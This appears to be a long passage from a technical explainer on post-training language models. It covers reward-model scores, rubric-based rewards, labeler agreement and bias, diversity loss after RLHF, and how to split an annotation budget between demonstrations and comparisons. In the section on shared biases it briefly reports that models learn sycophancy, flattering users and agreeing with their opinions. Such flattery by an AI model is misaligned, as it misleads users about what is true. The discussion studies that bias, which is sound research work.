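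Reward-model scores that aren't comparable across prompts do little harm during reinforcement learning, because the policy can only choose among answers to the prompt it receives. They matter more when a developer uses scores to decide which answers are good enough. For Llama 3, Meta treated training examples in the top quarter of reward-model scores as high quality. It also had a Llama model rate examples on a short fixed scale, and the two methods often disagreed. The lack of comparability across prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Meta kept the examples that either method rated highly.

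DPO has a related weakness because its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. If training halves the preferred answer's probability but cuts the other's to a tenth, the loss still falls. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta added the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, to help keep that answer's probability from falling.

Labelers can also record directly how good the responses are. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a related NVIDIA dataset, labelers chose from six degrees of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". The researchers removed every pair for which at least one labeler chose this option. That keeps the reward model from learning to prefer the better of two invalid answers, but it also discards the information that both were bad.

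In *HelpSteer3*, each piece of feedback begins with one of five ratings, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Such ratings can vary with how strict the labeler is, which led Ziegler and colleagues to use comparisons. Wang and colleagues tried to limit this variation by showing each labeler two answers before the labeler finalized feedback on either.

### Written reasons

Suppose a nurse compares two explanations and prefers the one that mentions fever, has headings and is 80 words longer. Her choice doesn't show which of these features mattered to her, though she could explain that in one sentence. Thousands of comparisons can separate the features' effects if the features occur independently, but careful answers are often longer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of care from the effect of length.

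More than 7,000 people contributed to *HelpSteer3*, and three to five of them wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer. The researchers used this feedback to train one Llama model as a critic and a second to edit answers in response to criticism. The table shows the results of using these models to improve the answers of Nemotron 70B, NVIDIA's version of Llama. The prompts in Arena-Hard are difficult, while most of those in AlpacaEval are easy.

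| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron criticizes and edits its own answers | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor, no feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained critic and editor, SFT only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, with reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

Feedback seems unnecessary on easy prompts, where the editor scored higher without it. On difficult prompts it added about 2 points, but the 95% confidence intervals, each about ±1.5 points, overlap. When Nemotron had not been trained on people's feedback, its feedback on its own answers was mostly to add detail, and the answers became 63% longer without improving on Arena-Hard.

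People also compared the original answers with those from a larger version of the system, which tried many drafts and criticisms. On 44 prompts, they preferred the larger version's answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

The improved answers can serve as demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 22,000 of them, its score on Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 55.5. Much of that gain may come from imitating Nemotron, the far larger model that wrote the first drafts.

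### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can also turn reasons into a rubric and apply it to any new answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, then used them as a source of reward:

1. A strong model reads a prompt and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, that a judge can check one by one.
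2. The same model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. A judge model scores each answer against the rubric.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher scores more probable.

If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of the criterion, the reward is

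$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A rubric for the worried parent might have these five:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how a vaccine prepares the immune system | Essential | 1.0 |
| Describes common reactions and when to call a doctor | Essential | 1.0 |
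| Names the main ingredients | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses an everyday comparison | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids claiming that vaccines kill viruses already in the blood | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the everyday comparison scores 3.6/3.9, or 0.92. One that makes the false claim and leaves out the ingredients scores 0.59. The order of the content doesn't affect the score, so a question-and-answer explanation can score as high as one that starts with the mechanism. The developer can also see why an answer lost points.

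In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, without fixed weights. This worked slightly better overall, but the reward is harder to inspect. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
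| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The most useful result for developers is that using expert knowledge to score a model's own attempts worked much better than training the model to imitate an expert's answer. Expert answers may therefore serve better as a source of criteria than as text to copy. Rubrics written by people did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer, so experts may not have to write every rubric themselves.

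But the benefit of the rubric format itself is less clear. Rubrics without a reference answer beat a reference-based mark by only 0.3 points, although the paper calls the advantage significant. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main HealthBench results, so the trained models may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on them. Some of the improvement did carry over to multiple-choice science questions, where training with rubrics beat training on the judge's plain mark by up to a relative 7%. None of the comparisons included a reward model trained on human rankings, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics work better than rankings.

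Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. The score was 34.9% with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with the full rubric. Removing the importance labels from the full rubric raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to list as pitfalls. A nurse who has heard many parents' misunderstandings might predict them better.

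A rubric based on a single reference answer can also be too narrow. In one medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that amount an essential criterion. An answer that gave good reasons for a different dose would lose those points. For open-ended prompts, the rubric's writer has to separate what every good answer needs from the choices one expert made.

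*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a later system that extends the method by building rubrics for open-ended questions from web material. The survey also reports that training on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-scored open questions worked better than training on either alone.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) criticizes rubrics that score answers one at a time, because they limit how finely a judge can distinguish answers and can be gamed. For example, two vaccine explanations may both score 0.92 even though one describes fever far more reassuringly. The paper proposes comparing the two answers directly, using criteria adapted to the pair under a fixed general rubric. This provides both the finer distinctions of a comparison and stated reasons.

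### What agreement rates show

Ouyang and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and Patwardhan and colleagues all measured how often two people chose the same answer:

| People | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT, labelers who produced no training data | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Reddit summaries, researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Reddit summaries, labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
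| GDPval, experts with each other | 70.8% |

Two people who chose between two responses by flipping coins would agree half the time. GDPval counts a tie against a win as half an agreement, so two people who chose at random among win, tie and loss would reach 56% agreement.

The remaining disagreement between labelers could come from mistakes or from differences in taste, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. If one answer in every pair really is better and each labeler independently identifies it 84% of the time, two labelers agree on 73% of pairs. They would also agree on about 73% of pairs if labelers never made mistakes, everyone agreed on 45% of pairs, and tastes divided evenly on the other 55%.

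Developers have reason to spend their labeling budget differently in these two situations. In the first, a majority vote of three labelers is right 93% of the time, so extra votes improve the data considerably. In the second, the vote on more than half of the pairs depends on which labelers the developer hired. A perfect reward model would predict a single labeler's choice 84% of the time in the first situation and 73% in the second. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models reached 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. Those models could therefore improve a lot if labelers disagree because they make mistakes, but hardly at all if they disagree because their tastes differ.

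To distinguish careless or weakly held choices from real disagreement, a developer needs several people to judge each pair, and ideally to judge it again some weeks later. A labeler who reverses her choice was careless or had no strong preference, while two labelers who keep making opposite choices probably want different things. To save money, the InstructGPT researchers had only one contractor judge each pair in most cases. They also tested reward models on groups of labelers left out of training, and accuracy fell only to 69.6%. The groups seem to have had similar tastes, but all the labelers worked from the same instructions.

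High agreement doesn't guarantee good judgment. Two people who always choose the longer answer would agree every time, and the InstructGPT labelers who agreed with each other most often had not taken the screening test. Agreement also depends on which answers are being compared. On GDPval, it was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

Some developers raise agreement by discarding unusual votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a dataset with three to five labelers per pair that keeps only the three votes closest to one another. This removes noise if the discarded votes are mistakes, and Wang and colleagues found that outliers in early feedback tended to be mistaken. But if five people split three to two because they want different things, the filtered data will show only the three who agreed.

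### Biases that labelers share

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that most labelers share, and preference training can enlarge it. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good explanations 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of 0.2. If the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, then under the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, the odds of producing the longer explanation rather than the shorter one are 7.4 times what they were under the reference model.

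Stiennon and colleagues limited how much length could vary in their study by using only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and asking for model summaries shorter than 48. Length still explained about a third of the gap between their preference-trained and SFT models with 6.7 billion parameters. Part of that third may reflect quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Chatbot answers can vary far more in length, and Chang and colleagues found that the longer answer won about 65% of the time on Chatbot Arena.

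Formatting is hard to separate from quality for the same reason. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check how its documents looked. Black squares, which had affected more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt also included instructions to check facts and be less wordy, so formatting probably explains only some of the gain. A client would reasonably care about black squares in a report, but headings in a short message to a worried parent may only make it look more thorough.

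A confident tone can raise or lower an answer's ranking. A labeler who doesn't check the facts may mistake a firm tone for knowledge. The InstructGPT researchers told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned the labelers' preference for caution.

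A model can also learn to flatter users and agree with their opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. Lambert describes this as a human weakness that labeling instructions often fail to cover, and asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers. A parent who believes that vaccines cause the disease they prevent may prefer an explanation that partly agrees, while a nurse judging the same pair of answers doesn't share that belief. But the parent knows better than the nurse what they wanted to learn, so using outside judges reduces sycophancy but makes it harder to tell whether an answer gave the user what they wanted.

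Some biases are easier to find and correct than others. Meta's researchers noticed too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in their early training data and used simple rules to remove or rebalance them. A rule for excessive agreement would be much harder to write, because the same sentence can be flattery to one user and a correct answer to another.

### Why rankings can still narrow a model

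In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models' outputs were less varied after RLHF than after SFT. Yet rankings should preserve variety better than single demonstrations, because if labelers like two approaches equally, both get the same score, and the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective keeps the reference model's ratio between them.

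Some loss of variety is good. If a model explains vaccines correctly in three ways and incorrectly in a fourth, its answers become less varied when it stops giving the incorrect one. A measure of how much answers differ can't show whether the lost answers were good.

But good answers can disappear too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the narrowing to people's liking for familiar text. Suppose an answer's score is its quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, measured by the log of its probability under the reference model:

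$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes common answers more probable and rare ones less probable, even when their quality is equal. The table shows this effect for the four approaches to the vaccine prompt, with each treated as a single answer and $\beta$ set to 0.1.

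| Approach | Reference model | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism first | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| Comparison first | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| History of smallpox first | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Questions and answers | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

When $\alpha$ is 0.3, labelers prefer the most familiar approach to the least familiar one only 60% of the time. They may consider all four approaches acceptable, but training on their choices almost eliminates questions and answers.

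A stronger penalty for leaving the reference model limits this effect. If $\beta$ is 1 instead of 0.1, the same preference for familiar text changes the shares only to 44, 30, 18 and 7%. Stiennon and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. However, a stronger penalty also makes the model move less towards answers that labelers prefer for good reasons.

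A model may still be able to give varied answers after training. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that asking a model for several answers, with a probability for each, gives more varied results than asking for one at a time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues similarly succeeded in getting answers with diverse values by requesting them. But someone who types only "Explain how vaccines work" will usually get the most familiar kind of explanation.

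## How to divide a budget between written answers and rankings

Demonstrations and rankings leave out different information, so a developer with a fixed budget will usually want some of each. InstructGPT's results don't show how much of each to buy, because the researchers added rankings without cutting the number of demonstrations. *Balancing the Budget*, by Raghavendra and colleagues, compares different splits of a fixed budget.

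### Five ways to split the same total

Their study covers more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of four tasks, they used totals of 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% were demonstrations and the rest were comparisons. They trained each base model with SFT on the demonstrations, then DPO on the comparisons.

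| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts | Labelers' choices between summaries | GPT-4o compares the output with a Reddit user's summary |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated existing answers | Highest-rated against lowest-rated answers | GPT-4o compares the output with an existing answer |
| Instruction following | Answers from the Tülu 3 data | Pairs from the Tülu 3 data | A program checks explicit constraints |
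| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions with correct results | A Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Correct final answer |

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more examples, the best split included more comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. The pattern was similar with KTO, another method that trains directly on preference data. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

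On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked as well as training on 20,000 with 75%. The larger set had 15,000 demonstrations instead of 1,250 and 5,000 comparisons instead of 3,750, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain why it did no better. Either the extra demonstrations had stopped helping, or fine-tuning on so many of them made the later comparisons less useful.

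### Why some demonstrations have to come first

Training worked well when demonstrations made up only a quarter of the data, but not when there were none. Applying DPO directly to base models barely improved the smaller ones on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but gained little in mathematics. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) similarly reports that DPO on a fixed dataset often fails to beat a large model trained with SFT unless it starts from one.

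A small number of demonstrations recovers much of the lost performance. Raghavendra and colleagues report that putting under 10% of the budget into demonstrations improved results on mathematics by 15–20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as they added demonstrations.

One of their test problems asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. Llama 3.1 8B gave these answers:

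| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | "The boots cost $200", with no working |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat the same meaningless sum |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and $104 |

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for leaving the starting model causes the problem. Under the policy that DPO aims for, a score gap of $\Delta r$ in favor of worked steps changes their odds as follows:

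$$\frac{\pi(\text{steps})}{\pi(\text{no steps})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{steps})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{no steps})}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose graders prefer worked steps to a bare answer 62% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the main experiments. If the base model shows its steps in 1 of every 1,000 answers, the best policy shows them in 13%. If SFT has first raised the share to 50%, the same preference raises it to 99%.

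Raghavendra and colleagues weakened the penalty by lowering $\beta$, but performance on mathematics improved only slightly. The penalty is probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, lowering $\beta$ should have helped a lot. In this example, halving $\beta$ would raise the share from 13% to 96%.

The comparisons may be another cause. Both solutions in each pair came from a model that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, so both would usually have shown their steps. A shared opening cancels in DPO's loss, so a base model can't learn to begin with "Step 1" from a pair in which both solutions begin that way, though it can learn this from a demonstration.

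A base model may continue the vaccine prompt with more exam questions, and comparisons between two good explanations do little to correct that. A few hundred demonstrations would teach the model to answer. A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model can probably spend less on demonstrations because the model already answers, but Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test such models.

Demonstrations don't always have to be bought separately. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes training a model with SFT on the preferred answer from each comparison, then with DPO on the same pairs. This saves money if the preferred answers are good enough to imitate. But Raghavendra and colleagues saw worse results in early experiments when they used the same prompts for both stages, so they used different prompts for each.

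### How well the results fit open-ended requests

Only two of the four tasks, summarization and helpfulness, are open-ended. The instruction-following test checks explicit constraints, such as a word limit, and the mathematics problems have one right answer. GPT-4o judged both open-ended tasks, so those results depend on one model's judgments. They also depend on its instructions, which limited a good summary to two or three sentences.

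The demonstrations also differ from those a developer would buy. For summarization, they were unpaid summaries by Reddit users, while paid labelers made the comparisons. The advantage of comparisons may partly reflect the greater care the labelers took. With summaries by good professional writers, it might be best to spend a larger share of the budget on demonstrations.

For helpfulness, the researchers used the highest-rated existing answers as demonstrations instead of having new ones written. They built each comparison from the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt, so it contained an answer as good as a demonstration and a bad one. At equal prices, such comparisons are unlikely to be poor value. But a nurse who ranks two explanations from a strong model rarely sees such a wide difference in quality.

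The comparisons also stayed fixed throughout training, so the study measured neither the benefit nor the cost of on-policy rankings.

### The same splits in dollars

Counting examples treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Suppose instead that a demonstration costs $70 and a comparison $10. These prices are only illustrative, but they are plausible for expert work on answers of moderate length. The two sets that performed equally well then cost

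$$1{,}250 \times \$70 + 3{,}750 \times \$10 = \$125{,}000$$

$$15{,}000 \times \$70 + 5{,}000 \times \$10 = \$1{,}100{,}000$$

The larger set costs nearly nine times as much for the same result, and demonstrations account for $962,500 of the $975,000 difference.

A developer with only $125,000 has to choose how to divide it between demonstrations and comparisons. The table shows what that sum buys at two prices per comparison, with demonstrations at $70 each.

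| Demonstrations as a share of examples | Demonstrations and comparisons, comparison at $10 | Share of money spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations and comparisons, comparison at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,785 and 0 | 100% | 1,785 and 0 |
| 75% | 1,704 and 568 | 95% | 1,339 and 446 |
| 50% | 1,562 and 1,563 | 88% | 893 and 892 |
| 25% | 1,250 and 3,750 | 70% | 446 and 1,339 |
| 10% | 781 and 7,031 | 44% | 178 and 1,607 |
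| 0% | 0 and 12,500 | 0% | 0 and 1,785 |

If comparisons cost $10 each and a quarter of the examples are demonstrations, the demonstrations take up 70% of the budget. Spending a quarter of the budget on demonstrations instead would buy only 446 of them, and the rest would buy 9,375 comparisons.

The table also shows why the price of a comparison matters so much. If a comparison costs $10, moving from demonstrations alone to the 25% mix means giving up 535 demonstrations for 3,750 comparisons. At $70, it means giving up 1,339 demonstrations for 1,339 comparisons. The total is still 1,785 examples, which is not far above the level below which SFT alone did best, so a developer paying $70 per comparison has much more reason to buy mostly demonstrations.

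Comparisons are still the better choice for larger budgets when they have the same price as written answers. At $70 each, $1.1 million buys about 15,700 examples, and the study's results favor comparisons at that number. A higher price for comparisons mainly raises the budget at which they become worth buying.

Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated different prices, with a demonstration costing between a fifth as much and ten times as much as a comparison. After some initial SFT, spending more on comparisons gave better results at most prices. SFT did better only with small budgets or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison. They tested only mathematics and instruction following, so the results provide no direct evidence about open-ended requests.

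The finding that SFT alone is best for very small budgets should also be interpreted cautiously. At $70 per demonstration and $10 per comparison, a developer with $10,000 can buy either 142 demonstrations, or 100 demonstrations and 300 comparisons. The main experiment compares the second option with 400 demonstrations, which would cost $28,000.

### How much the exact split matters

A follow-up study suggests that developers don't need to find the exact best split. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the same four tasks on Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, with up to 15,000 examples in most tests. For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best score covered 55–75% of the range from no demonstrations to only demonstrations.

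The range of good splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. It narrowed when the budget was measured in computing time, of which a comparison uses about twice as much as a demonstration. By that measure, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had only one split within 10% of the best on mathematics. The choice of split may matter most when a comparison uses more of the budget than a demonstration.

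However, a 10% margin can be very generous. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before any post-training and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. A score of 2.07 is within 10% of the best but barely an improvement. Wang, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a wide range of good splits can mean that no split helps much. They also scored summaries by word overlap (ROUGE-L), not by readers' preferences.

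Splitting the examples equally can also fall short of the best score. For Llama models on helpfulness, making half the examples demonstrations came within 5% of the best score in only 20% of cases. The researchers recommend trying five splits on a small model, then training the large model with the split in the middle of the range that worked well. In their tests, this choice came within 5% of the large model's best score 94.3% of the time.

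The trial runs cost only about $2 in computing time, but they need data. Testing demonstrations alone and comparisons alone at the full budget requires a full budget's worth of each. With $125,000 and the prices above, that means 1,785 demonstrations and 12,500 comparisons, which together cost about $250,000, twice the budget. The procedure makes sense if a developer already has data for a similar task or can have models produce it cheaply.

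Both studies used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for a model the size of GPT-2, the choice between LoRA and training all the parameters mattered more than adding a preference stage. That model is tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason not to treat a 25% share as fixed.

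### A thousand selected demonstrations

The best-known argument for spending little on rankings comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations and used no preference training. Crowdworkers then compared its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, many of them open-ended, such as a request for advice on helping a bright six-year-old make friends.

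In 65% of cases, the crowdworkers considered LIMA's answer at least as good as the one from OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% for Google's Bard and 43% for GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. The result shows that 1,000 demonstrations can turn a strong base model into a good assistant. It doesn't show that rankings would have been a waste of money, because the models had different pretraining and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether rankings would have improved LIMA.

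LIMA's training used no rankings, but readers' votes had helped select more than half of its 1,000 demonstrations. Four hundred were top answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with a score of at least 10 from users' votes. Another 150 were stories that the researchers picked from among the most upvoted posts in a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote 200 of the rest themselves and took 200 from wikiHow and 50 from an existing dataset. A developer who pays $70 each for 1,000 new answers would have to buy extra answers and discard the weaker ones to get similar selection.

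Zhou and colleagues used a smaller model to test the value of selecting training answers, with ChatGPT grading the model's responses from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Training on up to sixteen times as many filtered answers made no clear difference. This fits the result in *Balancing the Budget* that thousands of extra demonstrations brought no visible benefit.

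Demonstrations of something missing from the training data can still help a lot. LIMA's original data had only single-turn conversations. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. But 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests were too few, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

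Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is true, a small set of demonstrations should be enough. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the hypothesis on several families of models and called it "at best, an over-simplification". Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, so equal gains required ever larger additions of data. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, a handful of examples taught the style but left much room for improvement.

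These tests used benchmarks with objective scores, so they don't refute LIMA's result for advice and stories. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the debate has lacked clear definitions. Supporters point to how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, or how much a good prompt can achieve, and these are different claims. The claim about examples is the relevant one for a developer's budget, and the evidence for it is much better for style than for difficult reasoning.

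### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer also has to decide which comparisons people should spend time on, because buying more isn't enough if nobody checks their quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller initial set barely improved a reward model, while adding pairs that people and models had curated together improved it steadily.

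Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a model for most comparisons and people for the ones it was likely to get wrong:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices.
3. The method sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
4. It keeps the choices with strong agreement, reverses those with strong disagreement, and sends people some of the pairs where the reward model disagrees less strongly or has no clear preference.
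5. A new reward model trains on the human choices, repeated to give them more weight, and on GPT-4o's more reliable ones. Then the process repeats.

They tested this on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot conversations. They trained each final model with DPO on the resulting labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare that model's output with the output of a model trained with SFT alone. The table shows how often Claude preferred the DPO model's output.

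| Source of the labels | Chatbot conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Having people label 100,000 comparisons at $10 each would cost $1 million. If people labeled only 6% and a model labeled the rest, the human labels would cost $60,000 and the model's less than $1,000, at under a cent each. The saving would be smaller in practice because people would get the difficult pairs. If those took twice as long, the human labels would cost $120,000.

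The selected labels worked better than a full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy examples. But their best reward model for summaries matched human choices 89.6% of the time, which seems high for ordinary preference data. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs. Xu and colleagues' test pairs may have been easier or their labels less noisy, so 6% may not be enough for every dataset.

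Automatic reversal is also risky when readers want different things. Suppose a prompt makes clear that the reader is a nursing student, and GPT-4o correctly labels the technical explanation of vaccines as better. If plain explanations won in most other pairs, the reward model may score the plain one much higher, and the method would reverse a correct label. Having people who know the subject check a sample of these pairs would cost little and could reveal the mistake.
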